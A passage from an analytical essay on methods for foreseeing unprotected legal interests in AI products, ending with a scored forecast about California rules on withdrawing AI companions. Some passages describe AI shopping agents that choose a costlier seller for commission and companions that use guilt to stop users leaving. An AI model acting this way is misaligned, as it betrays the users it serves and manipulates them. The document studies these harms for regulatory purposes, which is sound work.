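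The result is uncertain until the court rules. Abigail Roberson lost by one vote, and Advocate General Jääskinen read the directive carefully and reached the opposite conclusion from the Court. Custers notes that there has been very little litigation on many questions about digital technology, so neither citizens nor companies can be sure what the old rights require. He also warns that judges who keep stretching a law will eventually take it away from its original purpose. Liu makes the more fundamental objection that a court can compensate only for harm the law already recognises as an injury, so a harm unlike any in earlier cases may never come before a judge in a usable form.

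Prediction is still necessary where the law has general clauses. The German court based its ruling partly on a forecast about behaviour, and the ruling's central term had appeared in Steinmüller's expert report twelve years earlier. Forecasters in a country with strong general clauses may therefore need evidence a judge can rely on more than they need draft statutes. An example would be an experiment showing that an AI companion's appeals to guilt keep people talking after they have said goodbye.

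## Methods for finding unprotected interests early

Before researchers can run an experiment on an AI companion's goodbyes, they have to decide that goodbyes are worth studying. Several methods can help them choose what to study. Some start from a product's business model, others from known harms, expert opinion or users' experience. Few of these methods have a track record to judge them by.

### The coverage matrix

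A coverage matrix is a table that compares what a product needs from its users with the laws that might protect them. The forecaster lists how the company earns money and what the product's training rewards. From this she works out what the product needs, usually some mix of users' time, disclosure, trust and compliance. Beside each need she writes the interest it affects, then checks that interest against tort law (which compensates people for wrongful injuries), consumer law, data protection law and human rights law. A cell counts as a gap if the user could get no practical remedy, even if some rule seems to apply.

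Suppose a company offers English customers an AI agent that shops and writes messages for them. Sellers pay the company commission, and the company trains its model on the purchases and drafts that users approve. People use the agent to save time, so the table has no row for time, but it has one for each of the other three needs.

| What the company needs | Interest at stake | Tort | Consumer law | Data protection | Human rights law |
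|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust: she lets the agent choose the seller | Having her agent act for her benefit | Weak: negligence seldom covers purely financial loss | Partial: sellers' payments may have to be disclosed, but she must discover them | Weak: she can see her data, but not why the agent chose a seller | Little: these rights mainly bind the state |
| Disclosure: it reads her messages and accounts | Keeping private facts and bargaining weaknesses from others | Partial: misuse of private information, breach of confidence | Partial: false privacy promises | Strong on paper: limits on use, duties of security | Partial: the right to private life supports the tort claim |
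| Compliance: she approves what it suggests | Making her own choices and using her own words | None: no recognised injury | Partial for purchases, none for letters | Little: she approves each decision herself | Untested: freedom of thought |

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives an example that fits the first row. A user wants an item for less than $500. The AI agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and pays $450 because its company has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty under agency law, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. The user may never learn that the cheaper offer existed, so even a clear rule would be hard for her to use.

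The example also shows that the table is missing a column for agency law. Adding one would still leave a gap in legal protection, because fiduciary duties (strict duties of loyalty, such as those lawyers and trustees owe) do not currently extend to conversational AI, according to *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026). Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* proposes that companies offering these agents take on a duty of loyalty to the user.

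The second row is the best protected. It includes facts that are not secret in the ordinary sense, such as the highest price a user would pay or her need to move house by Friday, but data protection law can cover them because they are information about her. The matrix is more useful for deciding what to study because it does not show gaps in every row.

The third row is the emptiest. Legal scholars writing for the University at Buffalo (2026) warn that automated shopping could erode the economic, psychological and social benefits of shopping on one's own terms. They also cite a survey in which most consumers said they would not want an AI agent to complete a purchase on its own. But an empty row doesn't mean the law should fill it. Someone who hates shopping may lose nothing by handing it over to an agent, and the problem of consent that made cognitive autonomy hard to protect applies here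 too.

### When lawyers disagree about the cells

The published exercise closest to this matrix comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the law firm AWO. In December 2025 they tested English law against four imagined AI assistants: one for mental wellbeing, one that managed purchases and investments, one that gave legal advice, and a companion that gradually shifted its user's politics. They found "no meaningful protection" against the harms, according to MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025).

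*UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* (Smakman, 2025) explains why rules that looked relevant often failed. An assistant sold for "wellbeing" probably escapes the rules on medical devices, because these depend on the maker's intended purpose. Data protection law entitles a user to general information about how a company processes her data, but not to an account of what the assistant did in her case. A court may also expect her to have limited her loss where she could, so relying heavily on the assistant could weaken her claim.

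Other lawyers have read the same law more favourably. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, concluded that English private law can largely deal with harm from AI, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). Ashurst's *DRCF* reports that four British regulators also hold that existing law applies to AI agents. But the taskforce's statement adds that negligence does not appear to have been applied to AI failures so far, according to the Law Gazette.

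The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the taskforce considered whether legal principles could cover a harm, whereas the institute considered whether a user could realistically obtain redress. The institute's standard is better for finding unprotected interests, but it is more speculative because someone has to guess how an imaginary plaintiff would fare. Two forecasters should therefore fill in the cells separately and look closely at the ones they disagree on.

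*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used the results of a project in which a language model classified documents by the AI risks they address. Of 684 American federal documents, 332 mentioned the security of AI systems, 82 mentioned overreliance and unsafe use, and 64 mentioned loss of human agency. Only 24 of the documents that mentioned overreliance and unsafe use described detailed measures, as did only 16 of those that mentioned loss of human agency.

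These counts show what officials write about, but they are a poor guide to what the law protects, because the collection includes proposals that never became law and mostly leaves out general law. Coverage therefore appears to fall furthest short of experts' vulnerability ratings in finance, which Hung and colleagues acknowledge is heavily regulated. The project had also compared its language models with human reviewers on only six documents. Such counts can suggest where to look, but someone must still read the general law.

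A coverage matrix requires a product that exists or that someone has described in detail. It includes only the interests the forecaster thinks of, and it does not show which gap a company will exploit. The shopping company, for example, might decide that a commission is not worth the risk of losing customers who find out.

### Taxonomies of vulnerability and emotional harm

A taxonomy can help with the column of interests. Researchers collect harms that people have reported or studied, sort them into types, and produce a checklist for examining a new product.

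*Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes five situations in which a warm, humanlike chatbot can hurt someone. The person may be in physical danger, struggling to control their emotions, at risk of being misled, handing over their decisions, or attached to the system. Each situation has signs that could appear in a conversation, such as distress when the chatbot is unavailable.

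Xu and colleagues prefer to identify vulnerability by situation rather than by listing vulnerable groups, because no list is complete and people's circumstances change. They imagine a 78-year-old who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse. Rules for older, ill and isolated people might all apply and conflict with one another. Someone else who is secure in January may be vulnerable by March after a divorce. Laws on AI companions that protect only minors would protect neither person. The paper still treats childhood as a reason for extra protection, since a chatbot may shape what a child expects from relationships without this showing in what the child types.

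*Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco et al., 2026) sorts emotional harms partly by how long they take to develop. One bad reply can hurt a person in a crisis. Other harms build up over many exchanges, and the slowest harms alter what a person cares about, so she may not notice what she has lost. Content moderation and tests of single replies miss the slower kinds because each message may look harmless. The taxonomy also includes harm to third parties, such as a friend the user no longer bothers to make up with after a quarrel. The coverage matrix would easily miss this kind of harm because it starts with what a company needs from its users.

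Both taxonomies are based on argument and earlier studies, not on tests of whether they help people predict harms. They make designers less likely to forget known harms but help less with harms that nobody has reported. A long checklist may also seem complete when it isn't.

### ECHO and the views of people affected

Experts may overlook everyday consequences that are obvious to the people who live with a system. *ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2026) therefore describes a framework in which members of the public, as well as a language model, judge what might go wrong.

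The researchers begin with a field, such as hiring, and list the people involved in it. They also consider five kinds of bias that can enter an AI system, for example through unrepresentative training data or use in a setting it wasn't designed for. For each bias they write a vignette, a short imagined case seen from one person's position. A hiring vignette might describe an applicant whom a tool ranks low because few people like her appeared in its training data. Participants and the language model then predict the resulting harms by choosing from an existing list, which includes lost opportunities, stereotyping and loss of control.

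The results go into an "ethical matrix", a format ethicists first developed to assess biotechnology in food production. Each row is a group of people, each column is a bias, and each cell lists the harms participants expected. When Tantalaki and colleagues applied the method to hiring and medical diagnosis, the expected harms varied with the field and the person's role. This supports the idea that a general list of AI harms is not enough. But the method records which harms people find plausible, and nobody has shown that those harms are the ones that later occur.

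ECHO's main limitation for finding unprotected interests is that it starts from bias. An AI companion that makes users feel guilty for leaving may have no bias and may be working exactly as its designers wanted. Researchers could adapt the method by replacing the biases with the needs in a coverage matrix. A vignette might then describe a user whose agent earns commission on whatever she buys, and participants could say what would bother them about this arrangement.

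### Writing scenarios

Scenario writers choose a few important factors, such as the state of the economy or the strength of regulation, and describe several futures in which these factors differ. They usually do this to prepare for more than one outcome. *A thousand Cassandras* (Coldicutt, Knodel and Williams, 2023) distinguishes this kind of foresight from forecasting, which answers specific questions about what will happen.

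RAND, an American research institute, first used scenarios in the 1940s, and Shell made them famous in the 1970s and 1980s by using them to prepare for oil price shocks. The best-known political example is the Mont Fleur exercise, held during South Africa's transition from apartheid. Twenty-two prominent South Africans with differing politics wrote four scenarios, which people have credited with helping to persuade the National Party to accept a negotiated settlement. Attempts to repeat the exercise elsewhere, including in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, failed. Mont Fleur is therefore evidence that scenarios can help opponents talk to each other under unusual conditions, but not that scenario writers can predict events.

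Scenario writers can also mistake present conditions they don't know about for future ones. One practitioner told Coldicutt and colleagues about an exercise where a group discussed how to prepare for four possible futures. She pointed out to the group that each was already happening somewhere in the world, and said she could tell them where. A group that wants to find exploited interests should therefore ask who already lives under the conditions in its scenario before working out the details.

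Narrow scenarios are more useful for finding legal gaps than broad ones such as "a world of ubiquitous AI". The four assistants in the Ada Lovelace Institute's scenarios each had a purpose, a user and a way of causing harm, so the lawyers had something specific to check.

### Delphi panels and horizon scanning

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. The method produces group judgements and a record of where the experts still differ.

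In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. "Overreliance and unsafe use" ranked 20th when experts rated the severity of risks in their own fields, but 8th when all of them chose the three risks that concerned them most. The severity scale may explain part of the difference. It counted a harm as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion or comparable damage to society. A slight increase in loneliness among millions of people is hard to rate on such a scale. Saeri and colleagues also suggest that people may worry more about vivid risks outside their own expertise.

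A more basic problem with using Delphi panels for this purpose is that experts mostly judge the items they are given. If the organisers leave an interest off the questionnaire, later rounds may not add it. An open first round, in which experts propose their own items, would help. Middling scores can also conceal disagreement, as they often did in the 2025 study. The experts reached consensus on 81% of the combinations of risk and group that they rated "extremely vulnerable" but on only 14% of those they rated "moderately vulnerable". Nobody can yet check their judgements, which concern the years up to 2030.

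Horizon scanning relies on evidence of change more than on expert judgement. Scanners choose sources, such as news reports, research databases and websites, and search them for early signs of change. They repeat the search later to see which signs have grown or faded. The output is a list of things to watch.

The choice of sources largely determines what scanners find. A team that reads patents and government papers will learn about new devices but little about how people feel when using them. Scanners can also mistake a repeated claim for a confirmed one, as readers of the literature on subliminal advertising could. Findings also go out of date quickly. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* describes a foresight paper by British regulators that sorted AI agents by how independently they act. The more autonomous types were still largely theoretical when the paper came out, but that judgement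 needs regular checking because the field changes every few months.

### Bringing foresight into law

Lawyers seldom use any of these methods. In 2012 Norberto Nuno Gomes de Andrade, a legal expert at the European Commission's research centre in Seville, argued in *The application of future‐oriented technology analysis (FTA) to law* that law traditionally reacts after events, and that the few legal studies of the future lacked a proper method. He proposed that lawyers use FTA, an umbrella term for foresight, forecasting and technology assessment, in research, drafting and enforcement.

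Backcasting, one of the techniques he recommended, starts from a desired future and works backwards to the steps that would lead there. A legislator might begin with the aim that by 2030 any adult can leave an AI companion without pressure. She would then work out what rule, regulator and evidence that would require, and when each would have to be ready. The technique suits legislators because they can influence the outcome, but it is less useful for discovering interests, since someone must already have chosen the goal.

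Gomes de Andrade supported his proposal with pilot projects, research consortia and academic programmes that were already using foresight methods. These examples show that lawyers can use foresight, but not that it leads to better laws. He also warned of dangers in applying it systematically. One danger, seen in earlier cases such as the subliminal scare, is that a scenario can lead lawmakers to ban something that does not work.

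A later proposal shows how foresight can repeat what officials already know. In *Mapping the future of technological innovations*, Böck and Kettemann (2024) propose that the European Union build foresight into law-making. They chose their main challenges, such as remote work, polarisation, cyber security and climate change, from the World Economic Forum's survey of global risks and an analysis by EU institutions. These subjects all matter, but officials were already working on each of them. Starting from an established list is reasonable for setting priorities, but it is a poor way to find an interest that has no name.

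In *Solving for X?* (2021), Hin-Yan Liu and Matthijs Maas observe that most strategies for governing AI deal with clear, separate problems that are already defined. They argue for a framework that looks for problems as well as solving them. Hung and colleagues' findings from the American documents support this observation. Risks with an established regulatory category, such as privacy and security, tended to get more attention than risks without one, such as those from interactions among many AI agents.

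It is hard to tell whether a search for problems has succeeded. Unlike a solved problem, which leaves behind a law or a working product, a newly found one may be real, trivial or imaginary. Because researchers who are rewarded for finding problems will find many, the search needs a second stage in which someone tries to show that each supposed problem is false or already covered by law.

### What digital rights organisations report

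In 2021 and 2022, Open Society Foundations, a large grant-maker, wanted to know whether better anticipating the future would make digital rights groups more effective. Coldicutt and colleagues interviewed eleven practitioners from countries including Bolivia, India, Kenya and Germany. Most of those they quote rejected the premise. One funding adviser said such groups were "constantly and endlessly spotting things that could go wrong" but lacked the means to respond.

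The interviewees blamed money and status. Grants pay for projects with fixed outputs, which leaves little time to write up a suspicion. One Kenyan practitioner said of early work on online content moderation in Kenya, Nigeria, Myanmar and South Sudan, "We were right, and look at the problem today." Companies would talk to the team, the practitioner said, but gave research grants and data access to researchers at better-known universities instead.

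The report's clearest example dates from 2014, when the bloggers Shafiqah Hudson and I'Nasah Crockett noticed that trolls on Twitter were pretending to be young Black women and posting extreme opinions. They recognised the fakes from social and linguistic clues and exposed them under the hashtag #YourSlipIsShowing. Policymakers and platforms largely ignored the campaign, which people now regard as an early warning of how trolling could damage democratic politics.

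Eleven interviews cannot show how often such warnings are right, and people remember the ones that came true. But the complaint fits several earlier cases. For example, Hugosson raised the issue of Swedish records being sold in 1967, and parliament acted six years later. If users and small groups already foresee problems but their warnings get too little attention, a funder might achieve more by paying someone to record and check those warnings than by commissioning new scenarios.

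### Signals that need no imagination

Complaints to regulators are a readily available source of evidence of exploitation. They are easy to count and come from people with something at stake, but they are much less useful when victims cannot see what happened. The shopper who paid $450, for example, would not know to complain until she learned of the $425 offer.

Incident databases and reporting duties depend on someone recognising an event as an incident. The EU's AI Act requires some AI developers to report serious incidents, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns of under-reporting, due partly to uncertainty about what the law requires. It notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software. A slow emotional harm is even less likely to appear in such records, because no single day stands out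 as the day it happened.

Lawsuits provide more detail, but they usually come late and favour harms that the law already recognises.

User forums show problems much earlier and in people's own words. People who post are not typical users, so a forum can show that a harm exists but not how common it is. A product's shutdown can also be informative. Figueroa mentions a group of women who suffered psychological distress when a popular "boyfriend app" suddenly closed. Their attachment would have been harder for outsiders to see while the app was running.

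Experiments on released products can reveal problems that users cannot detect. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) lists studies in which AI shopping agents overspent, agreed to unreasonable deals or showed systematic biases that varied between models. These were errors rather than paid favouritism, but a similar test could detect favouritism by offering the same item at two prices and making the more expensive seller a partner of the agent's company. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) turns five duties of human agents into events that researchers can check in a log. For example, an agent breaches its duty of loyalty if it commits the user to terms worse than her limit. Such a test can produce evidence for the first row of the matrix before any shopper suspects a problem. However, researchers need access to the product, and the company may change it the following week.

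### Attachment as a test case

Attachment to AI companions offers a rough test of these methods, because we know what evidence was available before 2023, and the first lawsuit over Character.AI came in October 2024. XiaoIce's developers described their engagement target in 2020. Studies of companion users appeared in 2020 and 2021, and some reported real benefits. In 2022, Linnea Laestadius and colleagues published a study, cited by Ifländer and colleagues, of users who had become too dependent on a companion and felt responsible for it.

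User forums would almost certainly have revealed the attachment, since users were describing it there. Horizon scanners would also have found it if they had read those forums or the academic studies, but probably not if they had read only official papers and technology news. An experimenter could also have said goodbye to the popular apps and recorded their replies. The methods for this existed in 2020, though nobody can say how many apps would have tried to make the user feel guilty then.

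A coverage matrix for XiaoIce would plausibly also have revealed the legal gap. The developers had said they wanted long engagement, the product obtained it through an emotional bond, and hardly any law gave a lonely but uninjured user a remedy. The forecaster would still have had to think of attachment as an interest, but Weizenbaum had supplied that idea in 1966.

Scenario writers could have imagined the bond. In the 2013 film *Her*, a man falls in love with his computer's operating system, but the film includes little about how the company that sold the system might profit from his love, which a legislator would need to know. A Delphi panel would probably have missed attachment or ranked it low, since experts placed the nearest category 20th of 24 for severity even in late 2025. ECHO would have missed it because no bias was involved. Incident databases and lawsuits would have been too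 late, and the two taxonomies that now include attachment did not yet exist.

This comparison overstates how well the successful methods work, because we know in hindsight which row of the matrix to read. The same forums contained many other worries in 2022, and a matrix for XiaoIce would have had other empty cells. Nobody has counted how many of those worries and empty cells would have been false alarms.

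## Making and scoring a forecast: a worked example

Forecasters can count their false alarms only if their predictions could turn out wrong. Such a prediction might concern the interests of people attached to an AI companion, who may lose it without warning when the company behind it changes or withdraws it.

### Replika and GPT-4o

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company tightened its age checks and removed erotic role play worldwide without warning users. Chatbots that used to flirt now replied "let's change the subject".

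*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analyzes 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the change to 141 a day after it, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. The share of negative posts did not rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update, so the change probably caused the reaction. In late March, the company let people who had joined before February restore their old companion.

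The same researchers asked 120 Replika users to rate from 0 to 100 how much they would mourn various losses. The average was 64 for their companion, 47 for a favourite brand and 75 for a pet. Replika's chief executive helped post the survey on the company's forums, so the answers probably come from unusually devoted users.

OpenAI's GPT-4o was a general assistant, but some people treated it as a companion. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users, then restored it within days after protests. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts from nine days of the protests, written by only 381 accounts. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks.

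OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users fifteen days' notice. By then only 0.1% of users chose the model on any given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts about the model from August 2025 to March 2026 and sorted them with a smaller OpenAI model. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship and 29% mentioned users' rights.

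OpenAI gives other customers more time. In *Deprecations*, it promises developers who build on its generally available models at least six months' notice before a model is retired, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. Business and education customers kept GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026).

Knox and colleagues list "vulnerability to product sunsetting" among the harmful traits of AI companions, and they count an update that changes a companion's character as a similar loss. They suggest that companies could buy insurance to keep the servers running, or commit by contract to publishing their code. The reactions to Replika and GPT-4o support their hypothesis that these losses hurt users, at least the most committed ones.

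It is less clear that anyone has exploited them. A company that retires an old model may save money, but it does not profit from its users' attachment. It would profit from that attachment if it withdrew a companion and then charged people to get it back. OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers in 2025, but nobody has shown that it removed the model in order to charge for its return.

Regulators can also cause these losses, as Italy's did. In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) predicted in February that laws to protect vulnerable users would lead to more such losses, and noted that no major platform had designed a proper ending for the relationship. The Chinese platforms that dropped their companion functions seem to support this prediction, but it had no date or number, so nobody can score it.

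### What existing law covers

China already protects part of this interest. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) reports that, under the country's 2026 measures, a provider that shuts down a service entirely must tell users in advance or, if it cannot, promptly publish a notice. Users must also be able to copy their chat history. A provider that refuses to correct a violation can be fined up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000).

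An article in the December 2025 draft, translated in Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, also required providers to take measures such as advance notice when they took "relevant functions offline". The final article on termination leaves this out. The draft would have covered removing one feature from a service that kept running, as Replika did, or retiring one model while the chatbot continued. The final rule probably covers neither.

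Under the European Union's 2019 directive on digital content and services, a company that makes a service noticeably worse for a consumer must tell her reasonably in advance. She may then end the contract free of charge, unless the company lets her keep the old version at no extra cost. This works well enough for photo-editing software, but a right to cancel is of little use to someone who wants her AI companion back. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report from the European consumer organisation BEUC, finds gaps in how EU law deals with AI companions.

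American legislators have concentrated on other dangers. Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *Common Chatbot Provisions*, sort the provisions of state and federal chatbot bills into six groups: transparency, age checks, content safety, professional licensing, data protection and enforcement. None is about withdrawal, and MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), which covers laws passed by the middle of the year, doesn't mention it either. A summary can miss a clause, so a forecaster should still read the statutes.

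### Writing the question

California is a convenient jurisdiction because it has passed two laws on AI companions and publishes its statutes. A forecaster could ask, "On 1 January 2030, will California have a law in force that requires companies to warn adults before withdrawing or changing an AI companion, or to let them keep it?"

New California statutes usually take effect on 1 January after they pass, so the date allows for three years of legislation. The answer is yes only if the law meets four conditions:

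- Its text names the withdrawal or alteration of an AI companion as something users need protection from. It does not have to use the word "right".
- It protects adults as well as children.
- It requires advance notice, or some way to keep the companion, such as continued access to the old version.
- A user, the attorney general or a regulator can enforce it.

The first condition determines whether a law names the interest. It excludes a general law on subscriptions, even one that helps people with AI companions. A company's promise or a court settlement doesn't count either. If a court's suspension of the law is in effect on that date, the answer is no. The conditions concern the wording of the law, so nobody has to judge whether a particular update changed a companion enough to matter.

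### Three probabilities

The forecaster can now split the forecast into three events. The first is that by the end of 2028 a court, regulator or published study documents an American company exploiting people's fear of losing a companion, for instance by charging to restore the companion. The second is that a Californian legislator then proposes a rule that would meet the four conditions. The third is that the rule is in force on 1 January 2030.

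The second probability must assume that the exploitation has been documented, and the third must assume both earlier events. The forecaster then multiplies the probabilities. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimated from data.

| Case | Exploitation documented | Rule proposed, given exploitation | Rule in force, given a proposal | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 50% | 30% | 9% |
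| Exploitation more likely | 70% | 50% | 30% | 10.5% |
| Proposal more likely | 60% | 60% | 30% | 10.8% |
| Passage more likely | 60% | 50% | 40% | 12% |

Adding ten percentage points to the smallest probability changes the forecast most. Even if exploitation were certain, the forecast would rise only to 15%. Someone with a week to improve it would therefore do better to use most of that time studying Californian politics rather than the harm.

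Examples from elsewhere give reasons both to raise and to lower the third number. China's measures went from draft to force in 200 days, going by the dates in Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance*, but the agencies that issued them did not need a legislature's vote. Arizona's governor vetoed a companion bill in 2026, as MultiState records, and Congress took thirteen years to pass GINA.

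The multiplication omits the cases where legislators act before anyone has documented exploitation, as they sometimes do and as Chile's did on brain data. These cases would still resolve the question as yes, but a forecaster who believed that rights arise only in response to wrongs would miss them. Suppose that, without exploitation, there is a 25% chance of a proposal and the same 30% chance that it takes force. This second route adds 40% × 25% × 30%, or 3%, bringing the full forecast to 12%.

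### Scoring the answer

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The best score is 0 and the worst is 1.

If California has no such law on the date, the 12% forecast scores (0.12 − 0)², or 0.0144. If it has one, the forecast scores (0.12 − 1)², or 0.7744. Someone who had said 50% would score 0.25 either way, and would look like a much better forecaster if the law passed.

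One result therefore proves very little, but over many questions the score rewards forecasters for stating what they believe. If events that a forecaster rates at 12% happen 12% of the time, her average score on them will be about 0.106. If she instead said 0% every time, it would be 0.12, and if she said 30% to sound more alarmed, it would be 0.138.

She should score the parts as well as the whole. Suppose researchers document exploitation in 2028 but nobody introduces a bill. The first forecast, of 60%, scores 0.16. The second, of 50%, scores 0.25, and the third has no score because its condition was never met. The full forecast still scores 0.0144, which looks excellent even though the first two forecasts were unimpressive.

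### How accurate forecasters are

*Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the best-known study of political forecasting, reports on predictions that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected from 284 experts over about two decades. The experts did worse than simple statistical rules, and their accuracy fell as they predicted further ahead. Tetlock later helped run a forecasting project for the American intelligence agencies, in which a small group of volunteers he called superforecasters did consistently better than the other participants. Most of the project's questions had answers within about a year.

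AI models are now serious competitors to human forecasters. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published results from ForecastBench, its running comparison of people and models. Superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.081, and the best model tested by then, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. The institute projected that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028. Much stronger models have come out since then, so superforecasters may no longer be ahead.

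Neither group's record transfers easily to the California question. ForecastBench draws on prediction markets and data such as prices and economic statistics, and the questions it has scored so far mostly had answers within months. A law recognising a new interest several years from now is a different sort of event. The scores are not directly comparable either. If 12% of such laws pass, a person who answers 12% to every question will average 0.106, close to GPT-4.5's score, even if they can't tell one bill from another.

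Good political forecasters can also misjudge the technology. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached it in July 2025. A similar mistake about how attached people will become to their AI companions would distort the first probability and perhaps the second.

### Few precedents and unclear outcomes

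Forecasters usually begin with a base rate, the share of similar past cases in which the event happened. The table of lags can't supply a sensible one because of how its cases were chosen, even though seven of the eight have an enforceable rule. A sample this small would not help much even if it were fair. For example, if one of four comparable bills had passed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 81%.

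A forecaster can look for a larger class, such as all California bills on chatbots, or all consumer bills that require notice. The chatbot bills are more similar to the case being forecast, but there are fewer of them. She should write down the rate from each class before settling on a number, since otherwise she can easily choose the class that supports her first guess.

The outcome may also be less clear than the question. Wu recounts that in September 2025 OpenAI confirmed ChatGPT might move a sensitive or emotional conversation to a different model, regardless of which model the user had chosen. A law requiring companies to disclose such switches would concern a change to someone's companion, but perhaps only for a single conversation, so it is unclear whether it would count. Two people could test the wording by separately applying it to a dozen invented laws like this one, then rewriting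 the conditions wherever their answers differ.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

The forecast may also change what it predicts. If a company reads it and promises everyone six months' notice, exploitation becomes less likely and legislators have less reason to act. The forecaster's probabilities will then look too high, even though her warning did some good. Companies do respond to such pressure. Lai quotes an August 2025 post in which a user complained of losing GPT-4o "without prior notice", and the following January OpenAI gave users fifteen days' notice.

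A forecast can also bring about what it predicts. A campaigner might show a legislator the 12% figure as proof that the problem is serious, and the legislator might then introduce the bill. Critics of the American data centre faced the first of these problems.

Publishing the forecast is better than keeping it secret until 2030, which would protect the score but warn no one. The forecaster can publish it with a second forecast that applies only if no major provider promises adult users at least thirty days' notice by the end of 2027. If a provider makes that promise, the second forecast is void, and she records the date of the promise and the reason the company gave. This won't prove that she caused the promise, but it prevents the company's change of policy from counting as evidence that she misjudged what would have happened without it.
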